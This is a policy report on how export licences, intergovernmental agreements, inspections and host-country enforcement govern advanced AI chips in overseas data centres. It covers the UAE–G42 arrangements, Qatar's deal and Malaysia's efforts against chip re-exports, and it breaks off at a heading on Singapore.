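# Safeguards for AI chips and data held across borders: agreements, audits and transparency

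## AI chips and data held abroad: who depends on whom

Safeguards for AI chips and data held across borders are the agreements, inspections, technical tests and legal limits that apply when a data centre is in one country, uses chips subject to another country's export law, and processes data from a third. The exporting state, usually the United States, is the government whose export law covers the chips. The host government is that of the country where the data centre is located. The operator is the company that runs the data centre and sells or uses its computing power, and the customer sends it data and work. The exporting state can refuse further chip shipments, the host government controls the land and electricity, and the operator has physical access to the machines. The customer mostly has to rely on the others' accounts of what happens in the data centre.

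### What the building holds and why it is abroad

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of servers. Each server holds several advanced AI chips, which are processors powerful enough at training or running large AI models to fall under US export controls. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Fast memory sits beside the chips, and network links join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one task. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists certain servers and certain high-bandwidth memory as controlled items, along with the chips.

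The machines also hold information worth stealing, including customers' data and model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), written for developers of American sites, reports that foreign adversaries target data centres for their concentrated sensitive data, their controlled chips and their control systems, which an intruder can manipulate. The same equipment carries the same risks abroad, where the exporting state has less say over who guards it.

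Much of the move overseas is due to electricity. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that permitting rules and limited energy supply hold back construction in the United States, while other countries offer capital, available power and quick approvals. Egan also wants American chips in partner countries so that Chinese chips do not take their place. One campus planned in Abu Dhabi would reach five gigawatts, 500 times the ten-megawatt level at which exporters should examine a data centre more closely under US guidance.

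A single project can tie several countries together. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* describes a $1 billion investment in Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced in May 2024, which included a data centre, cloud services and AI research on local languages. The data centre is on Kenyan territory, under Emirati ownership and subject to American export law, and a cloud service can have customers anywhere with a network connection.

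### How export law follows a chip

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named destination or user, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They also cover re-exports, which send the item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which give it a new user or use within the same country. Either can need its own licence. The United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods that never enter the country, because a foreign factory made them with American technology. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen of these "foreign direct product" rules.

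Whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on lettered country groups. Group A:5 contains trusted partners, for which BIS allows more licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying). Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules usually list Macau alongside D:5. They also apply according to where a firm's ultimate parent company is based, so BIS treats a Singapore firm with an ultimate parent in China as it would a firm headquartered in China.

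Countries can move between export-control groups. *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), records that Cambodia left group D:5 in February 2026. Membership of a favourable group does not guarantee access to chips. The United Arab Emirates entered A:5 in July 2026, but under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), only its government agencies and companies that BIS has approved by name can receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

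BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious attempt so far to govern where the chips go, set its limits in that unit. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and then relaxed the requirement by tier. Companies based in a list of favoured countries could have received chips there after signing a certificate. Elsewhere, a small-order exception would have allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 of the chips in the example above. Bigger buyers would have had to seek approval as validated end users and meet security and reporting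 requirements. Arms-embargoed countries would have stayed under a policy of denial. Morgan Lewis likens the scheme to wartime rationing.

US export rules for AI chips have changed direction several times in four years. BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, with most requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and that same month it reached AI agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates' new status took effect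 on 10 July 2026. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally repealed most of it, extended licensing to five more countries and began controlling remote access. The repeal left in place an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

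### Renting a chip without holding it

Remote access is the use of chips over a network by a customer who never holds them. For almost eighteen years US export law treated it very differently from a shipment because of a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether cloud computing fell under the export rules. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask a customer's nationality. It was also not ordinarily the exporter of any results the customer sent abroad.

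Under the opinion, a provider was still exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or technical instructions that were not public. The separate ban on knowingly assisting missile, chemical or biological weapons work also still covered services. BIS based its answer on the facts in the company's letter, which described customers storing data or running set programs. Neither the letter nor the opinion discussed training large AI models.

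The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that a foreign customer uses on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that no export of software takes place, even when the user is a foreign government. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two opinions together meant US controls did not stop a data centre from serving customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

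The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by attaching the licence duty to the chips. In outline, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Wiley reads this as a material narrowing of the old position, not a complete reversal. That seems right, because the service by itself is still not an export, but the hardware used to provide it is now subject to conditions. In the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served such customers. Morrison Foerster call those assertions contestable, and their validity matters to operators that relied on the 2009 letter.

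### What each party fears

The exporting state's oldest worry is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a place or user that the licence or the law does not allow. Egan reports that smuggling has given China illegal access to advanced chips. Remote access lets a restricted company use chips that stay where the licence allows. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that such access could help train models for weapons development and cyber-espionage. Exporting states also worry about theft of the models. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies from favoured countries keep certain model weights abroad only in facilities that met set security guidelines, but BIS abolished the special classification for those weights in November 2026. Egan also worries that some partners could build more computing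 power than the United States has if nothing restrains them.

Host countries' first fear is losing access to chips. A government that has committed land and electricity to a data centre still needs US approval for the next generation of chips. Egan, who favours wider American exports, concedes that the Diffusion Rule's caps showed other nations that the United States was willing and able to control their access, and that even close allies have called for non-American alternatives. Brazil's experience supports this fear. In July 2025 Egan recommended a tailored partnership to draw Brazil closer to the United States. Sixteen months later BIS put Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the new licence requirement took effect on the day of publication. US-headquartered companies there can still receive chips without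 a licence if the exporter reports the transactions, so the burden falls hardest on local firms.

Hosts also fear that outsiders will read their data, because public records or citizens' files may be stored on machines whose operator answers to a foreign government. Egan groups this fear under partners' "sovereignty" concerns and proposes technical privacy protections to address it. Encryption does not, however, remove the threat of losing supply.

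Operators worry about liability mainly because of how US export rules define "knowledge". The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to look. General Prohibition 10 goes further and forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty for violations that it had reason to know about, the first of its kind according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm acknowledges that data centres are not police forces and that many of their judgements about customers will be wrong. Foreign law can also conflict with US requirements. For example, a Chinese customer may be unable to sign a contract acknowledging that US export controls apply to it.

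Customers fear exposure, so a safeguard that satisfies another party can worry them. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 explained that a cloud provider could not see what its customers were running, which many customers would consider an advantage. By May 2025, BIS was telling exporters to treat a customer's refusal to disclose its headquarters or ultimate parent as a warning sign. Each answer that reassures the exporting state also gives the operator, and perhaps two governments, a little more knowledge of the customer's business.

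### What makes a promise a safeguard

A safeguard has four parts: an obligation, evidence that the obligation is kept, someone who checks the evidence, and a consequence if the check fails. Many arrangements include an obligation but provide little of the other three.

In January 2026, a US rule published in the Federal Register opened case-by-case licensing for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. To qualify for that review, a third party in the United States must test the chip and confirm that it performs as specified. The Chinese buyer must also have demonstrated sufficient security procedures, but the exporter, which has an interest in the sale, certifies this. The third-party test measures the chip's speed and doesn't cover what happens to the chip after delivery.

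The Diffusion Rule's certificate for buyers in favoured countries was weaker still. A buyer would have signed once, promising among other things not to pass the chips to companies based outside the listed countries without permission. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or nearly 16,000 chips of the kind described earlier. A signed promise is very poor evidence of what a buyer actually does. Morgan Lewis warns its clients that such self-certifications cannot outweigh other signs of a violation.

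Penalties need the same scrutiny, because they have little effect if nobody expects the exporting state to use them. Fines on companies are routine. BIS has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, or downgrade their export status, but taking either step against a close military partner would also hurt the United States.

It also matters who sees the evidence. Disclosure to the licensing government lets BIS act, but a host parliament or foreign customer learns nothing from a certificate that only BIS sees. Disclosure to the partner government can support joint enforcement, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the authorities there. Only public disclosure lets outsiders judge whether a safeguard works. The Emirates rule is partly open to the public. Anyone can read the list of approved companies, but the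 explanation BIS published with it doesn't include the number of inspections or diversions found.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a site's defences would help an attacker, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. But partial disclosure is usually possible. For example, companies commenting on the November rule may submit evidence to BIS confidentially if they justify the secrecy and also file a public version.

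## Licences and agreements between governments

An export licence lets chips leave the country, but many of its terms apply only after the chips arrive. The recipient may have to turn away certain customers, admit inspectors and send regular reports. Governments have also made agreements in which the host government promises to protect the technology and the exporting government promises to supply it. The United States has combined licences and agreements in several ways in the Gulf since 2024. In July 2026 it stopped requiring chip licences for a short list of recipients in the United Arab Emirates.

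### What a licence asks after delivery

An applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS gave examples of conditions for data centres, including physical and network security, a ban on access for people working for blacklisted companies, limits on the computing power supplied to countries of concern, and visits by US officials. BIS planned to fit the conditions to the risks of each case.

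US law generally keeps licence information confidential, so outsiders mostly learn about conditions when a company chooses to describe them. Microsoft mentioned its conditions in a November 2025 statement, reprinted by UAE Perspectives as *Microsoft Announces $15.2 Billion Investment in the UAE* (2025). The company credited its early licences for the Emirates largely to its work on meeting their "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions", which it did not list.

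A data centre can also come to need a licence long after lawfully receiving its chips. Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its owner or operator needs one once the data centre begins supplying significant computing power to a company with a parent company in China. Data centres that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

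Under section 750.8 of the export regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A suspension stops the next shipment but doesn't remove chips already installed, so the exporting state has most leverage over a buyer that is still waiting for chips. The Emirates, for example, waited for much of 2025. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US officials were holding up a purchase of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips because they feared that China could gain access to the technology. The officials were also debating whether to sell directly to a company owned by the Emirati national security adviser.

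### Pre-approval for data centre operators

In October 2024 BIS introduced its data center validated end user programme to speed up licensing without loosening controls. The US government would vet an operator thoroughly once, and exporters could then ship to it without a licence for each order. Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo.

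The application required an operator to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and to describe its dealings with organisations on the main US blacklists. The operator also had to explain how it guarded each site, which employees could access the machines, how it logged activity and how it kept out prohibited suppliers. It also had to estimate how much computing power each type of use would need, an estimate that reviewers could compare with later activity.

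Host governments also had a role. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State would consider whether the operator's government had given assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, and the quality of that government's export controls. BIS told interested operators that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. But a separate BIS description of the programme says only that the required assurances "may include" some from a government.

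Once approved, an operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS every six months. Companies that re-exported chips to the operator also had to report every six months, giving quantities, values and addresses. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. On paper, this covers most of what a safeguard needs, because BIS could compare the two sets of reports with each other and with what its officials saw. The public would have learned only the names of approved operators, from a list in the regulations.

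Evidence that any data centre operator used the programme is hard to find. The companies with most to gain from it were building in the Gulf, and their known shipments in 2025 went ahead under ordinary licences and individual authorisations.

Its present status is also unclear. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule reworked the programme into "universal" and "national" approvals. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations checked in late August 2026, still contained guidelines for both. Both also required an operator to have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulations in November. Its summary of that decision does not mention the 2024 programme, which leaves open whether the original version is available again.

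### Microsoft and G42, April 2024

The Emirati arrangements began in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, whose chairman is the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Microsoft took a minority stake, its vice chair Brad Smith joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud.

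The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments and described it as a binding assurance to them. According to Microsoft, it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks, and the companies promise to meet or exceed US standards in each. Microsoft has also mentioned a compliance system built on "auditing standards", but its announcements do not name an auditor, reproduce the clauses or explain what would happen after a breach.

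*Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the Biden administration reluctantly approved Microsoft's sales and required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

Microsoft's seat on G42's board gives it information about the company that a visiting inspector would not get. But Microsoft also owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services, so it would lose money if it reported a serious breach. Until July 2026, much of the agreement's value to the US government therefore depended on the export licences that backed it, which Microsoft needed for its own data centres in the Emirates.

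### The May 2025 partnership and the first chips

Thirteen months later the two governments announced an agreement of their own, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, along with the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the main public terms. G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies. The UAE commits to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", and the two governments will work together on stronger customer checks. The computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. Outsiders can check this last promise most easily, by seeing which companies move in.

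The announcement contained no chip numbers. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that the administration was considering more than a million advanced chips for the Emirates, and that it was unclear whether there would be any restrictions on who could use them or for what. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected many details of such deals to stay undisclosed. It suggested judging the deals on chip numbers, main beneficiaries, security measures and concessions, though only Congress and the executive branch would be able to see some of this information.

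Microsoft disclosed that licences granted under the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the Emirates. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, under what Microsoft called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised sales to two AI companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, puts the limit at 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but it is unclear whether the companies share that limit or each have their own. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) attributes the full 35,000 to the Emirates, which suggests that each company had its own limit.

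These numbers use different units. Microsoft's 60,400 is a count of A100 equivalents, and because the A100 dates from 2020, it represents far fewer of the GB300s the company planned to ship. The November limit counts actual GB300s. Estimating how much computing power the United States has allowed into the Emirates therefore requires converting one unit into the other, and neither company has published an inventory by site that outsiders could use to check the result.

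By May 2026 the first batch had arrived, according to Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington. His remark appears in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which gives 2026 as the year the campus's first 500 megawatts would come into service.

### Pax Silica and G42's voluntary monitoring

The Emirates made two further commitments between the first authorisation for G42 and the end of licensing. On 14 January 2026 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, part of a US State Department initiative on economic security that covers AI, computing and critical minerals. The embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands among the other participants, and presents the signature as evidence that the United States trusts the Emirates with its technology. But ten months later BIS put Singapore on its list of countries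 with an unacceptable risk of diversion, so a place in Pax Silica may not show such trust, and it does not secure a supply of chips.

The other commitment came from G42. In February, The National (2026) reported that the company had announced "its intent to develop and implement an enhanced assurance framework" for American chips. The embassy describes a pilot, the Common Operating Picture, that is supposed to show US partners in real time who is using G42's clusters and keep cryptographic records of each piece of work. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it, saying it "could allow" American policymakers full transparency, and called it voluntary.

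A working system of this kind would give the US government far better evidence than a signed certificate. But the embassy's page sometimes describes a pilot and sometimes describes continuous monitoring as if it already covered every cluster. G42 could also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement without breaking any published rule, and the July 2026 regulation did not make the system a condition of the company's approval.

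### The end of licensing for approved companies, July 2026

The July rule works by removing a country from the licence requirement and then putting most of it back. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced the chip licence requirement only for certain country groups and for companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. One of the groups still subject to licensing was D:4, for missile-technology concerns, and the Emirates belonged to it. Moving the Emirates out of D:4 and into A:5 would have freed every buyer in the country. BIS therefore kept a separate requirement for the Emirates and exempted a list of names, which the Federal Register text divides into three groups:

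- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for advanced chips only.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The American companies and the government agencies can also use a broader exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military and other sensitive goods. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters that G42 and Core42 cannot use this broader exception. The state-backed investment firm MGX is not on the list, though BIS said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. Restrictions on prohibited users and uses, such as weapons work, still apply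 to everyone.

Other Emirati companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and decide within 30 days. BIS assesses the applicant's compliance record and ability to comply, along with US security and foreign policy interests. The Departments of Defense and Energy had a role in the 2024 programme's reviews but have no named role in this procedure.

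The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply in the ordinary way to keep it. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 planned to become an American company owned mainly by US investors. A change of ownership would bring more of G42 under American jurisdiction, but the machines and most of the people with physical access to them would still be in Abu Dhabi.

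The names of the companies on the list are public, but much less is public about their duties. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved", while the 2024 programme would have tied approval to particular sites. The rule also has no equivalent of that programme's six-monthly operator reports. G42 may have privately accepted equivalent duties, under the May 2025 framework or in correspondence with BIS, but outsiders cannot tell from the published text.

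BIS expected the change to remove about 50 licence applications a year, across all the goods it affects, and to save applicants 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. That saving is tiny compared with the value of the chips. Each of those applications also gave BIS a chance to ask questions and attach conditions.

### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the draft for large orders

Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment. It signed a Strategic AI Partnership with the United States in November 2025, the same month that Humain and G42 gained their authorisations. But Saudi Arabia is outside the A:5 group, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint on the July rule, and the list of approved recipients covers only the Emirates.

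A draft US rule in early 2026 would have made such bargains more uniform by requiring investment, inspections and assurances from governments for orders above 200,000 chips. Exporters and host countries could then have known the requirements in advance. The July rule for the Emirates does not include this threshold, nor does BIS's summary of the November rule, which regulates by destination, customer and corporate parent. The exchange of chips for investment continued in individual deals. BIS said the Emirates had committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post, but the July rule does not require them.

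Qatar's agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, exceeds the draft's threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce agrees to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qai, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The security requirements cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, "like prior deals with other countries in the region". BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis".

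By Carnegie's four measures, the announcement is fairly open about numbers and beneficiaries. It is vaguer about concessions, since it refers to a $1.2 trillion economic partnership from May 2025 without identifying any commitment specific to the chips. On security, it lists subjects but does not explain which customers Qai must refuse, how often BIS will visit, what reports Qatar or the operators must send, or how a violation would affect the remaining shipments. The limit is also looser than it looks, because the announcement does not define an advanced chip or express the total in processing performance. If Nvidia's 2028 chips are several times as powerful as today's, Qatar could receive several times as much computing power within the same limit.

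Qatar's terms leave the United States with more control than the July rule does. The Commerce Department has agreed to authorise exports to Qatar up to a ceiling and until an end date, and it can slow later shipments if the early ones go badly. Under the July rule, a listed company in the Emirates can keep ordering without asking for permission.

### The argument over the Emirates

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees export controls, has made the fullest public case against the July rule. In a letter to the commerce secretary dated 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren objects that the Emirates belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which countries coordinate export controls on sensitive goods. Reuters confirms that it is the only A:5 country outside them. Warren also points to the Emirates' long history as a transit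 point for illegal shipments to China and elsewhere in the Middle East, and cites Politico's reporting that the administration overruled career staff who had warned of the risk.

In the letter, the committee's senior opposition member asks whether the department analysed the danger of Chinese military or intelligence access to G42's chips and whether other agencies raised concerns, and requests copies of any analysis. The need to ask is evidence that the administration had not fully briefed Congress. By contrast, Microsoft says that in 2024 it consulted members and staff of both parties in both chambers and changed the assurance agreement in response. BIS issued the July rule without prior public comment, as export control law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November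 rule, attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Legislators who want to know who weighed the risks may therefore need to question officials outside BIS as well.

In her letter, Warren also raises the president's business interests. Companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon invested in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, before the rule was written. MGX used the venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report, covers these links and adds that the rule itself contains no evidence that they influenced the decision. The timing is a good reason for Congress to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the rule was part of a deal.

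It is also unclear what the United States gained, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip export controls under Biden, wrote on X that the exports would worsen a severe chip shortage and slow American AI development, Il Foglio reported. Better inspections cannot answer McGuire's objection, because it would hold even if every chip stayed where it should. The promised matching investment could answer it if it produces more data centres in the United States, although money alone does not produce more chips.

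To justify removing the need for licences, BIS cites the Emirates' export controls and its own officer in the country, but also Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the decision to the Emirates' growing role in Washington's Iran strategy and to revenue for American technology firms. It may be reasonable to reward an ally, but military cooperation is poor evidence of whether a data centre keeps out prohibited customers. G42 had also held its first direct chip authorisation for less than eight months when BIS removed the requirement.

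Officials had answered similar criticism in 2025. The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on "strong security guarantees" in the agreement and a White House spokesperson on Emirati promises to align national security rules with American ones. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that China would have liked to make the same deals. Sacks's point has some force, because refusing to sell could push Gulf states towards Chinese suppliers. His argument supports selling chips to the Emirates, but it does not establish how much inspection or secrecy the sales should involve.

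In reply, the Emirati embassy points to the country's record, citing Emirati-backed ownership of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for the US military, and the 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Ambassador Al Otaiba insists that the country is "not hedging" between American and Chinese technology. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has also dismissed some of the commentary as inaccurate and says the new export status will strengthen AI security.

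The nuclear agreement the embassy cites is also a precedent for public scrutiny. US law requires the president to submit such agreements to Congress, and their texts are public, so legislators could read the Emirates' nuclear commitments before American suppliers relied on them. The AI partnership has not been through a comparable process. Warren's letter warns about access and diversion but does not allege that G42 has misused the chips it received under licence. Neither side has published the inspection results or usage records that would show how the company has handled the chips.

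## What host governments can do and have done

American officials have no authority to enter a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, regardless of the terms of an export licence. The host government can send in police and customs officers, stop shipments at the airport, make local companies hand over their records, or let foreign inspectors in. Malaysia did not class AI servers as controlled goods until mid-2025, and Singapore still declines to enforce other countries' export controls as such. Both have since done more under pressure from Washington, but in different ways.

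### Six jobs for a host

A host government can take on six jobs, and each needs its own legal powers and staff.

| Job | Legal power | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| License data centres | A law that makes a permit a condition of building or operating, with power to refuse or withdraw it | Officials who can trace a company's owners |
| Keep a register of chips | A duty on importers and operators to declare chips and report when they move | Record keepers, and technicians who can compare the entries with the machines |
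| Control re-export | A permit requirement for outgoing and transit cargo, with power to open and seize it | Customs officers who can recognise an AI server, and analysts who choose what to open |
| Admit or join foreign inspectors | Government consent, and a domestic power of entry in case the operator refuses | Police or customs officers to accompany the visitors |
| Prosecute fraud | Offences covering deception and false declarations, with access to bank and company records | Financial investigators and prosecutors |
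| Protect the site | Laws on trespass and critical infrastructure, with power to vet staff | Police, emergency services and, against armed attack, the military |

Several of these jobs depend on the register. Customs officers can search outgoing cargo, but without a record of the chips that came in, they cannot tell whether any have already left. Inspectors also need that record to tell whether any chips are missing from a data hall.

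A host government would not need a large staff to inspect data centres. In November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were in operation (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Visiting each of the 55 twice a year would take 110 visits, or about two a week. Finding staff who can trace a buyer's ownership through several countries is harder.

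Operators and host governments disagree least about physical protection, because both want it. An operator can hire guards, but only the state can arrest intruders or defend a site against an armed attack. The recent disputes in South-East Asia have instead been about where chips go and who uses them.

### Malaysia checks chips on the way out

In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, according to Fortune, which cited a Financial Times interview with the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz. Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centres.

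Malaysian law gave the task force little basis for action. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes the trade ministry's response in June 2025 to journalists' questions about a Chinese company's use of Malaysian data centres. The ministry said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, but it did not identify a Malaysian law that a data centre would break by serving a Chinese customer.

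A month later the government began requiring a permit for American AI chips to leave Malaysia, including those only passing through. Imports need no licence, and operators have no legal duty to reveal their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A chip that stays in Johor, the country's main data centre region, needs no permit, even if a company in Shanghai uses it full time. This gap is large, because people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

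Malaysian customs has enforced the permit rule. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers on 15 October, and that customs valued the chips it seized that month at about 49.5 million ringgit. Officials linked the shipment to a network behind at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit (roughly $25 million). They had called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation but had announced no charges. Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips leave without a permit, so the share that customs catches is unknown.

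Malaysia was still considering a data centre law in November 2026. The new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia could use these disclosures to start a register. As Johari described it, the law would collect information from applicants, so it is unclear how it would treat the 55 data centres already running. He did not mention disclosing customers or updating the information when an operator adds or sells chips.

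On the same day, Johari explained why the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The next day the ministry said that it had not cleared the company and that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were regular monitoring. By 19 November Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, in a story AsiaOne carried as *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry may have learned something that week, but American pressure also grew sharply. Johari still said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

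*Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will help the ministry review past shipments. The national investment agency is also advising every operator not to host, rent space to or serve seven companies that the United States blacklisted on 24 November. The advice doesn't bind operators as a licence condition would, but an operator that ignores it may find it hard to buy American chips again.

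On 1 December, twenty months after Washington asked Malaysia to track the chip shipments, Johari told Parliament why enforcement was proving difficult. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He asked the United States to name the importers so that Malaysia could enter them in its own registry and monitor whether the equipment was later moved elsewhere. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to a lack of proper records on chip customers.

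The American list might be less complete than Johari hopes. Until November many chips could be exported to Malaysia without a licence, so BIS would have no applications from those buyers. Nvidia and the server makers probably have better records.

Malaysia could also start a register of advanced AI chips without American help. Customs already handles paperwork for incoming cargo, so the government could record new arrivals by requiring importers to declare them. It would need outside help mainly with the chips already in the country.

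### Singapore relies on fraud law

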